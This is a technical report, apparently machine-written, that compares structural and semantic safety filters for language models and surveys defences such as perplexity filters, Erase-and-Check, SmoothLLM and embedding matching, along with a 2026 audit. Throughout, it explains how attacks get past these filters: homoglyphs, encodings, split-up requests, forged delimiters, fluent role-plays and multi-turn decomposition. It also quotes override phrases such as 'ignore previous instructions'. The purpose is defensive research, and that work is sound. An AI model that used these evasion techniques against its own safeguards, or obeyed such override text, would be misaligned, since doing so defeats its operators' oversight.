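# Combining structural and semantic filters in LLM safety systems

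## What structural and semantic filters look at

A safety filter for a large language model (LLM) is a program that examines the text going into the model and decides whether the model may answer. Structural filters examine a prompt's form, meaning its characters, encoding, text patterns and statistics, and the arrangement of its parts. Semantic filters examine what the prompt means or asks for. A combined filter uses both form and meaning. There are two types: a layered filter combines the verdicts or scores of separate filters by a stated rule, while a joint model evaluates form and meaning together and gives a single verdict.

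Developers combine structural and semantic filters because each misses some attacks. An attacker can get past a list of forbidden phrases by rewording a request, and past a model that expects plain English by encoding the request in odd characters. Measuring whether the combination is worthwhile requires knowing what "structural" and "semantic" mean in a given system, because authors use both words loosely.

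### Attacks and verdicts

Most filters either allow a prompt or block it, but some have more options. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter for AI agents, which are LLMs that act through tools such as a command line or a database. The filter can also attach a warning to an action or refer it to a human reviewer. A filter can run while the model writes. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which the model starts writing at once and the system withholds the text until the filter has reached a verdict.

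The attacks are of two kinds, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its safety training should prevent. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. It is direct when the attacker types it into the prompt, and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or the output of a tool. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same division, according to the news site MeriTalk.

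Prompt injection works because an agent reads trusted and untrusted text together. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tool outputs all sit in a single context. Separators mark them off, but the model still processes them as one sequence, and text from an untrusted web page can imitate text from a trusted user.

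Filters differ in which of these attacks they cover, so a figure for "attacks caught" means little without knowing which attacks were tested. Yin and colleagues test only jailbreaks that a user types in, not injection through documents and tools. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, trains a filter on attempts to take over a model's instructions and excludes harmful requests that make no such attempt.

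### Recall, false positives and attack success

In a hypothetical test, a filter receives 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts and sends the ones it doesn't block to the model.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes, model refuses | Filter passes, model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 30 | 10 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 80 percent. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, here 20 percent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that are rejected. It is 3 percent counting only the prompts the filter blocks, and 4 percent counting also the ten that the model refused. Both definitions are in use, and Yin and colleagues count refusals by the whole system.

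The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that end in a harmful output, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. For a filter on the input it is the product of two numbers:

ASR = miss rate × share of missed attacks that succeed = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Of the two factors in the attack success rate (ASR), only the miss rate measures the filter. The other measures how often the model behind it complies with missed attacks. If the same filter were used with a model that complied with 150 of the 200 missed attacks instead of 50, the ASR would triple but recall would not change.

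The attack success rate can depend heavily on the model itself. Yin and colleagues ran their attacks against Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, with no filter, so recall was zero throughout. The success rate ranged from 0 percent on one set of handwritten jailbreaks to 83 percent on prompts produced by an automated random search. No filter could have lowered the rate on the handwritten set.

Definitions of ASR also differ between papers, and sometimes within one. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a layered filter called PromptScreen, defines ASR as the share of *unblocked* attacks that succeed. By that definition, the ASR in the table above would be 25 percent instead of 5. One PromptScreen configuration let through 719 of 1,456 attacks, of which 15 succeeded, and the reported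 ASR of 2.09 percent is 15 out of 719. For another configuration, the paper reports 0.27 percent, which is 4 successes out of all 1,456 attacks. Dividing by the 499 attacks that passed the filter would give 0.80 percent.

The paper also treats "harmless" as the positive class, which reverses the usual convention. Its main classifier has a "specificity" of 96.5 percent, which most papers would call recall on attacks. Its "sensitivity" of 87.0 percent means that it blocks about 13 percent of harmless prompts. The paper's discussion mistakenly cites the specificity as evidence that harmless prompts rarely get blocked.

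### Three things that authors call structure

"Structure" most commonly means surface form, which includes characters, encodings, fixed phrases, and the statistics of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). *AlcaTRAz* (2026) uses the word this way when it describes a defence that rewrites each prompt with a tree of transformation rules, to break up the "structural patterns" of a jailbreak while leaving the semantic content of ordinary requests intact. Base64, which represents data in a restricted set of letters, digits and signs, is also part of surface form, so a filter can detect it without decoding it.

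Yin and colleagues instead mean how the parts of a request fit together, which is better called arrangement. An attacker can cut a harmful question into pieces, store the pieces in a Python list, and ask the model to assemble them and complete the program. Each piece may be an ordinary word, spelled normally, and the harmful request exists only once the model has put the pieces together.

The third meaning of "structural" concerns whether text came from the operator, the user or outside. Wang and colleagues describe a defence called Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish data from instructions, and they call these markings structural. In the same survey, they use "structural encoding" to mean attacks that use Base64 or ASCII art.

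Unlike the other two, source is not in the text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which an ordinary document contained a harmlessly worded instruction. This was a real indirect injection, but three detectors scored it 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale where 1 means certain attack. The paper's explanation is that the detectors respond to content and not to structure, by which it means the position of an instruction inside someone else's document. The same sentence might be a perfectly good request if it came from a user. A filter that receives only a string cannot determine who wrote it unless the system supplies that as a separate label. It is therefore best to treat source as an additional input and keep the term "structural filter" for filters that examine surface form and arrangement.

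The survey by Wang and colleagues groups defences differently, by where they intervene. Of the 41 papers it covers on defences against prompt injection, up to October 2025, 18 work on text, 7 on the model's weights or internal states, and 16 on the actions that an agent takes. The text-level group consists of 11 papers on detection filters, which judge the text, and 7 on prompt enhancement, which changes the text without giving a verdict. Prompt enhancement can mark off outside data, add defensive instructions or rewrite the input.

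The survey divides detection filters into those that call an LLM and those that use something smaller. A builder can use this division to judge cost and speed, but not to tell whether a filter responds to form or meaning, since a small classifier can pick up some meaning and an LLM can check form.

### Two tests for classifying a filter

Two experiments show whether a filter is structural or semantic better than any label does, whatever its designers intended. The first rewords a prompt but keeps its meaning, and the second changes the meaning but keeps the form. A filter whose verdict changes only in the first experiment depends on form and is structural. One whose verdict changes only in the second depends on meaning and is semantic. If the verdict changes in both, the filter is combined.

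Both experiments are imperfect. Changing the meaning nearly always requires changing a few characters, so "the same form" has to mean the smallest edit that changes the meaning. The tests are also better at showing dependence than independence. One flipped verdict shows that a filter reacts to wording, but ten unchanged verdicts are only weak evidence that it doesn't.

**A regular expression**, the simplest kind of structural filter, is a pattern that matches strings of characters. One might match "ignore previous instructions" with or without "all" after "ignore". Attackers get past such patterns with paraphrases and synonyms, a weakness that *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes in rule-based tools generally. The patterns also match harmless text, such as a security article that quotes the phrase. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of more than 1.2 billion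 web pages for 3,963 such phrases, after which the researchers validated every match by hand.

Yang makes the same point about agents' actions. A command that sends routine usage data to a server can look almost exactly like one that sends stolen data to an attacker. After Yang wrote extra rules for cloud systems, accuracy on unseen actions rose from 48 to 56 percent, but it did not change in the three categories where the correct label depends on intent. Yang concludes that rules cannot separate such cases "by construction". This goes a little too far, since a destination is also text and a rule can list bad ones, but the argument holds when the attacker sends the data to an address that the rules allow.

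**A perplexity score** measures how badly a reference language model predicts a text. For a prompt *x* of *n* tokens, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give it as

$$PPL(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A filter blocks prompts above some threshold. This suits attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that breaks down a model's refusal and usually ends up with gibberish. Pratap and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90 percent of GCG strings score above 1,000.

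Replacing gibberish in a prompt with a fluent role-play that makes the same request brings the prompt's perplexity back down to the normal range, but swapping a harmful noun for an equally common harmless one barely changes it. Perplexity is therefore a structural measure, even though a language model computes it.

Pratap and colleagues define a *semantic* jailbreak partly by this weakness, as fluent text with ordinary perplexity and no short stretch of tokens whose removal would make it harmless. A perplexity filter detected none in 3,000 test records, but the study drew on only 100 jailbreak prompts, and the result nearly follows from the definition.

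**An embedding comparison** is harder to classify as structural or semantic. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The filter compares a prompt with stored attacks and blocks it if it is too similar to one of them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The aim is clearly semantic, but *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two sentences that differ only by the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. When one of them was negated, the similarity was 0.98.

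*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines the problem systematically, though for agent systems rather than attack filters. In all 180 comparisons, reversing a sentence's meaning with a minimal edit moved the embedding less than restating the sentence faithfully. However, the reversals shared most of their words with the original (an average overlap of 0.715, where 1 is complete), while the restatements shared hardly any (0.062). In a design that controlled for this overlap, reversal moved the embedding *more* in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore reflect both meaning and wording, and a filter built on them is likely to react to both. In ordinary text, the effect of wording can outweigh that of meaning.

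**An LLM judge** is a language model instructed to decide whether a text is harmful. Some judges are guard models, which developers train for that one job. Yang's tests show that judges respond to meaning. On a set of actions where intent mostly decides the verdict, four judges were right 84 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for rules.

Semantic filters also respond to wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased a language model's responses and scored them with six guard models. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 for safety, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The two are not quite equivalent, since only the second mentions unsafe conversations. Depending on the guard model, 36 to 75 percent of responses first rated confidently unsafe had at least one paraphrase that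 flipped the label, compared with under 1 percent of those first rated confidently safe. These rates do not carry over directly to input filters, because the study tested responses rather than prompts and because trying more paraphrases makes at least one flip more likely.

On the input side, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) finds that trained defences rely on the position of text, trigger words and topic instead of malicious intent. Strictly speaking, an LLM judge is a combined filter, though it relies more on meaning than on structure.

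### Two hard cases

Rao and colleagues call their main classifier semantic. It converts a prompt to lower case, removes punctuation and the most common English words, reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and computes a TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weight for each. In the standard version, a word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of documents in a reference collection and *d* is the number that contain the word, so rarer words get more weight. A linear support vector machine then multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and uses the total to determine whether to block the prompt.

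Word counts ignore word order, so sentences with different meanings can look identical. In the textbook example from York University's lecture slides *Vector Space Model*, "John is quicker than Mary" and "Mary is quicker than John" get the same vector. Rao and colleagues also count short runs of words, which restores a little of the order. Stripping common words may lose more information than this recovers. Widely used lists of such words include "not", so "reveal the password" and "do not reveal the password" become identical once these words are removed.

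*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the consequence for a similar classifier, which assigned an injection probability of 0.717 to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky and 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Such vocabulary is common in harmless text about security. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 198 of the 872 difficult harmless prompts that the benchmark took from outside sources.

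On the two tests, this classifier is a structural filter whose features happen to correlate with meaning. The label is partly justified, because a prompt about explosives uses different words from one about bread, but the classifier responds only to that difference in vocabulary. Corll, whose own filter applies the same kind of classifier to runs of three to five characters, calls the result "sparse lexical modeling, not semantics", which is a better description.

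DoubtProbe presents the reverse problem. Its structural branch consists of three prompted modules. The first breaks the request into typed blocks of content, and the second rebuilds the request from those blocks alone. The third compares the rebuilt request with the original and blocks the prompt if important content is missing. Yin and colleagues reason that a request hidden inside a code puzzle will lose important content in this process, while a plain one will not. A language model performs every step, and it can hardly judge which content is important without understanding the text.

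The branch is structural by the rewording test. It should let a harmful request through when the user states it plainly and block the same request in a wrapper, which is why DoubtProbe has a separate semantic branch for plain requests. The result of the other test is less certain. A check on form alone would block even a bread recipe hidden in the code puzzle, so if the recipe got through, the branch would be checking for harm. The harmless prompts in the evaluation do not show which would happen, because they are ordinary instructions and suspicious-looking questions, not attack wrappers with harmless contents. The language model also adds a weakness that a pattern or a word count does not have, since Corll warns that the text under inspection can contain instructions that alter such a detector's behaviour.

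The labels in papers are therefore poor evidence of what a filter does. A phrase list placed in front of Rao and colleagues' classifier would be labeled as one structural filter and one semantic filter, but the tests suggest that both respond to vocabulary. An attacker who rewords a request may well get past both at once.

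## Building a structural filter, and where it fails

A structural filter usually converts a prompt to a standard form, decodes anything encoded, searches for known attack phrases, and computes statistics such as perplexity. Many systems also mark text from outside sources before the model reads it. These steps take little compute and catch many crude attacks, but a harmful request in ordinary prose can pass all of them.

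### Normalising the text

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many characters that look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are indistinguishable on most screens, but a search for "password" fails if someone has swapped in the Cyrillic letter. Attackers can also split a word with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. A language model can often read the altered word anyway.

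Normalisation reverses these changes. A standard Unicode conversion called NFKC replaces variants such as full-width or circled letters with the ordinary letter. It doesn't change Cyrillic letters, because they belong to another alphabet, so the filter also needs a table of look-alikes. It needs a rule for removing invisible characters too. Looking up each character in a table takes almost no time.

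The main drawback of normalisation is that it damages harmless text. NFKC turns x² into x2, and a look-alike table turns Russian words into nonsense. Removing all invisible characters also misspells some Persian words and splits many emoji into simpler ones. A builder can avoid most of this damage by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, which are rare in harmless text. The builder can also normalise a copy for the filter and give the model the original, but then the filter checks a different text from the one the model reads.

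Normalisation also removes evidence. *SilverSpeak* (2024), a study of using look-alike characters to fool detectors of AI-written text, explains that tokenizers treat these characters differently from the originals, which raises the text's perplexity. A filter that measures perplexity only after normalising will miss this increase, so it should also score the raw text, or at least record how many characters the normaliser changed.

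### Finding and decoding hidden text

An attacker can also encode the whole request, for example in Base64 or in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. This works when the model can decode the text but the filter can't. Wang and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and found 4 on such encodings.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects encoded text by measuring the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of adjacent pieces that occur most often in its training text, so a common word usually becomes a single token. Encoded text contains few common combinations, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a passage of 613 characters into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, the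 same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any text below a threshold, which was 2.92 for this tokenizer.

To test the method, Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including Base64, binary and reversed text. With the best threshold for each of four tokenizers, the filter correctly classified 99.7 to 99.9 percent of the original and encoded texts. The check adds almost no computation, since the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway. However, the harmless texts were all English prompts, so the accuracy may not carry over to other traffic. A file hash or a licence key also breaks into short tokens, and the filter would presumably flag those too.

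Languages such as Chinese and Arabic are harder to handle because ordinary text in them also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which often splits a single Chinese character into more than one token. This lets the filter recognise such scripts and avoid mistaking them for encoded English. They did not test encoded text in those scripts, such as reversed Chinese, so an attacker might be able to get it past the filter.

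A long harmless passage can raise the average enough to hide a short encoded one. The method works on as few as about three tokens, so the filter can instead slide a small window along the prompt and check each stretch separately.

Once the filter has found encoded text, it can block the prompt, delete the encoded part, or decode it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes a sanitiser that deletes Base64, web addresses and non-printable characters. Deletion is simple, but it ruins an innocent request to explain what a Base64 string contains. Decoding preserves such requests and gives later steps readable text to check. The filter has to decode repeatedly, up to some limit, because attackers can nest encodings. If the attacker invents a cipher and explains it in the prompt, a standard decoder won't work, and the filter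 can only flag the text as odd.

### Matching patterns

The filter next compares the decoded text with a list of regular expressions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports tests of prompt-shield, an open-source tool by the paper's author, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks that played no part in the tool's design. With only its regular expressions switched on, the tool detected 64 percent of the attacks in one benchmark, 55 percent in another and 85 percent in the third.

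The differences mostly reflect the kinds of attack in each benchmark. The patterns caught about 92 percent of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions and about 99 percent of attempts to send data out. They caught only 35 to 45 percent of subtle indirect injections, in which the planted instruction has no override keywords. Adding patterns helps little with these injections because their wording can be harmless.

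Looser matching catches some paraphrased attacks. The same tool has a detector based on sequence alignment, which biologists use to find related stretches of DNA. The detector compares a prompt with known attack phrases and tolerates inserted words and synonyms. On one benchmark, it raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are real attacks, from 0.033 to 0.378. It added no false positives among that benchmark's 56 harmless prompts, but on a harder set of 339 harmless prompts containing attack-like vocabulary, the false positive rate rose from 0.9 to 3.8 percent. Even so, pattern matching is fast and easy to inspect.

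### Scoring perplexity

Patterns can't list the strings of an automated attack such as GCG, which generates a new one each time, but a perplexity filter can catch them. The formula in the previous section is equivalent to

$$PPL(x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{1/n}$$

In words, take one over the probability of each token, multiply the results together, and take the *n*th root.

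Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, 4. If a strange token with a probability of 1 in 80,000 replaces the last one, the product becomes 2,560,000 and the perplexity rises tenfold, to 40.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) includes an example of how much a typo can raise perplexity. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000, about where the original perplexity filter for GCG performed best, would block that sentence because of the typo.

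Long prompts have the opposite problem. If the prompt in the calculation had 100 tokens and a perplexity of 4, the same strange token would raise the perplexity only to about 4.4. An attacker can therefore hide a short string of gibberish in a long passage of normal text. The usual fix is to compute perplexity over short windows and flag the prompt if any window scores too high.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the whole-prompt and windowed filters against GCG on five models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. At most 1 percent of the GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6 percent of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an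 average of 9 percent, reaching 16 percent for one model.

Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping roughly one in ten honest requests would be unacceptable for any service. They suggested passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them, which is an early argument for a layered filter. Perplexity is well suited to that role because it can require very little extra computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, notes that a model computes the necessary probabilities during normal operation.

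The Gemini report also identifies code, web addresses and mathematics as harmless text at risk of being flagged, because all three can have naturally high perplexity. In its tests, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text.

Perplexity can also miss encoded text. When Zychlinski and Kainan scored their encoded prompts with three small language models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate them from the originals. One likely reason is that some encodings are very regular. Binary text, for example, is almost all ones and zeros, so each token is fairly easy to predict. Counting characters per token detected encoded text that perplexity missed, which is a good reason to use both.

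### Marking text from outside

The steps so far ignore where the text came from. Developers can mark outside text by putting delimiters around it and telling the model to treat whatever is between them as data. Spotlighting, the marking method mentioned earlier, can also change the text itself, for instance by putting a rare character between the words to mark all of it.

Marking outside text with delimiters doesn't block harmless prompts, and it adds only a few instructions and tokens. But if the delimiter is always the same, an attacker can write a closing delimiter into a web page and follow it with a fake user instruction. The system should therefore generate a random delimiter for each request and remove any copy of it from the outside text.

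Even a delimiter that nobody can forge is only a hint, because the model still reads the whole context as one sequence. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that the text-based ones were efficient but failed against sophisticated attacks.

Marking can also make an agent less useful. For example, an agent asked to set up a program by following its configuration file has to obey instructions in outside text. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside text, which the benchmark tasks rarely need. Developers should therefore include tasks that need outside text when they test a marking scheme.

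### Erase-and-Check

By 2023, an attack called AutoDAN was getting past perplexity filters with natural-looking text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erase-and-Check, a defence designed to also work against attacks that nobody had written yet. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit *d*. A semantic filter classifies the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if any of them is classified as harmful. This report calls that a combined filter because a structural search supplies the texts that a semantic filter classifies.

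Suppose an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request, and *d* is 20. After 15 deletions the suffix is gone and the filter sees the bare request. It doesn't matter what the suffix said. The guarantee states this for a whole set *H* of harmful requests:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[\mathrm{EC}(P+\alpha)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[\mathrm{harmful}(P)] \quad \text{for every suffix } \alpha \text{ with } |\alpha| \leq d$$

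The left side is Erase-and-Check's recall on the requests with a suffix α attached, and the right side is the filter's recall on the same requests without one. The guaranteed figure can therefore be measured without running an attack. It was 92 percent on 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100 percent on 120 harmful requests with a small trained classifier.

The guarantee holds only if the attack consists of a harmful request plus at most *d* added tokens, and the filter detects the harmful request once those tokens are removed. Kumar and colleagues also describe versions for text inserted in the middle of a prompt or scattered through it, but these need many more checks. For scattered tokens, the small classifier took 0.3 seconds per prompt when *d* was 2 and 28 seconds when *d* was 6.

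More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program looks more harmful without its last few words. In the suffix version, both filters still labelled at least 97 percent of harmless prompts correctly. But those prompts came from ChatGPT, and real users may write less tidily.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes. On one model, changing 10 percent of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack success rate from 98 percent to below 1 percent. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A judge decides whether each response is harmful, and the system returns one of the responses that match the majority verdict.

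The guarantee rests on a condition that Robey and colleagues call *k*-instability. A suffix is *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. Let α now stand for the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that the whole defence succeeds is then

$$DSP = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

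which is the probability that at least half the copies are safe.

For Llama 2, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10 percent of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. Nearly every copy breaks the attack if *k* is 5, but no copy can if *k* is 20, because only 16 characters change.

The vote raises the defence's success rate when individual copies usually succeed and lowers it when they usually fail. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. With an α of 0.3, it succeeds only 15 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

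SmoothLLM takes a lot of compute because it needs *N* responses for every prompt. It also makes harmless prompts harder to read. When it changed 5 percent of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, later found that the condition rarely holds exactly, even for the attacks it was meant to describe. As they changed more characters in attack suffixes, the success rate declined gradually and never quite reached zero. They proposed a weaker condition, under which an attack survives *k* or more changes with probability at most ε. For GCG on Llama 2 with random character swaps, six changes were enough to bring ε down to 5 percent. This guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on measurements for a particular attack and model, and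 they tested only two models of 7 billion parameters each.

Other researchers replaced random typos with rewording. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites each copy before the vote, and a trained component chooses the type of rewriting. The paper claims a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than earlier defences in tests on three models and three attacks, but it offers no guarantee. Rewording should destroy a gibberish suffix and leave an honest question intact, but it would probably also leave intact a harmful question written in plain prose.

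### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested this weakness in August 2026. They ran six defences on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were fluent role-plays, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings, and some attacks spread a request over several turns. The tests produced 13,800 records, one for each combination of prompt, model and setting. A guard model judged the responses, and three people checked a subset of its labels. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down the condition each defence relies on and what they expected to happen if the attacks violated it.

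With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 single-turn prompts, so nearly all the information about single-turn defences comes from the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30 percent of the tokens in each copy of the prompt, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
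|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 11.5 |

No defence helped consistently. The perplexity detector raised no alarm in 3,000 records, which are the same 100 prompts repeated for six models and five thresholds, and 346 of these records were successful jailbreaks. The detector compared ten-token windows by a ratio instead of applying a threshold to the whole prompt, so the test did not cover every kind of perplexity filter.

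Erasing more text made no difference either. Pratap and colleagues removed the last 10, 30 or 50 percent of each prompt, and the mean success rate was 13.16 percent every time. If the attack had been in a suffix, erasing more text should eventually have removed it and left only the request.

Puzzlingly, the researchers count 91 successful jailbreaks in this test among records in which every shortened version was "unsafe". If the filter assigned that label, Erase-and-Check as Kumar and colleagues define it would have blocked all 91, because one harmful version is enough for it to block a prompt.

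In one case, changing characters seemed to do harm. Under SmoothLLM, the attack success rate against Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 percent. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos disturb the wording the model has learned to refuse but preserve the meaning. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the p-value is about 0.03, with no correction for the study's 30 combinations of model and defence.

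Other results in the audit also suggest considerable noise. Erase-and-Check and perplexity filters, as their designers describe them, can only block prompts, so they can't turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 percent under Erase-and-Check, and Gemma 4 from 0 to 5 percent under the perplexity filter. Pratap and colleagues attribute these increases to the defences, but random variation between runs or a difference in set-up seems a better explanation. The same variation could account for part of the change in Phi-4.

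The sixth defence was a monitor that reads the whole conversation after each turn. Pratap and colleagues gave it a running total of evidence, which rises after a suspicious turn, falls after an innocent one, and triggers an alarm above a set level. They tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which an attacker splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking questions. Of these, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 87.9 percent of those jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all the single-turn prompts, was jailbroken 75.7 percent of the time.

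The monitor also raised 523 alarms in conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, which the researchers call false positives. If all 6,000 conversations were attacks, as the test description suggests, many of those alarms may have correctly identified failed attacks. The low recall is a more reliable finding, but it applies to the audit's own version of the monitor, since the original publication did not specify how to add up the evidence. It also can't be attributed to structural filtering alone, because an LLM scored half of the conversations and a keyword list scored the other half.

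### Why the theorems survive

None of these results contradicts the guarantees of Erase-and-Check or SmoothLLM, because a guarantee against short-suffix attacks does not cover attacks that have no suffix.

The proof for Erase-and-Check applies only when one of the shortened prompts is a harmful request that the filter would recognise. When a role-play spreads the request throughout the prompt, deleting the end leaves a shorter role-play with the same intent. The filter also checks the full prompt, so the method is no worse at catching attacks than the filter alone. But it adds little or nothing in this case, and its success depends on how well the semantic filter understands the role-play.

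For SmoothLLM, the formula predicts this failure. A fluent request usually keeps its meaning when a tenth of its characters change. When it does, breaking the attack takes more changes than SmoothLLM makes, so α and the defense's probability of success are both zero.

Each guarantee therefore covers only certain attacks. Erase-and-Check's 92 percent applies to harmful requests with a limited amount of added text, so it can't be compared with 92 percent recall on a mixed set of jailbreaks. In the audit's single-turn tests, choosing a model that refuses well mattered more than choosing any of the defences.

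For the audit, Pratap and colleagues used prompts that were already public and assumed that the attacker did not know which defence was in place. An attacker who did know could choose or rewrite prompts to get past it, so the audit's attack success rates are probably lower than those a determined attacker would achieve.

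## Building a semantic filter, and where it fails

Structural filters miss harmful requests written in fluent prose because such prompts have an ordinary form. A semantic filter tries to catch them by their meaning. Most semantic filters compare a prompt's embedding with those of known attacks, run a small trained classifier, or ask a language model whether the prompt is harmful. All three designs can catch rewordings that a phrase list misses, but they may also flag harmless prompts about security, and their accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar text.

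### Comparing embeddings

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how to build a semantic filter. The builder collects known attacks, embeds each with an encoder model, and stores the embeddings in a database. When a prompt arrives, the filter embeds it with the same model, computes its cosine similarity to each stored attack, and flags the prompt if any similarity exceeds a threshold. The builder can add new attacks to the database without retraining.

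For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, so only their directions matter.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a stored attack has the embedding (3, 4, 0), and two prompts arrive with embeddings (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Each of these vectors has length 5. The first prompt's similarity to the attack is (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, and the second's is (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter flags the first and passes the second.

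*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests several similarity thresholds for a detector that links similar queries. A threshold of 80 percent worked best. Thresholds of 90 to 95 percent reduced recall because related attacks no longer counted as similar, and thresholds of 60 to 70 percent kept recall high but linked too many unrelated queries. The 80 percent threshold may not suit another encoder, since some encoders give unrelated texts higher similarity scores than others do.

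The design's main weakness, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* points out, is that it can't catch an attack unlike any in the database. It also inherits the sensitivity to wording described earlier, so a threshold low enough to catch a thorough rewording of "ignore your instructions" might also flag "never ignore your instructions".

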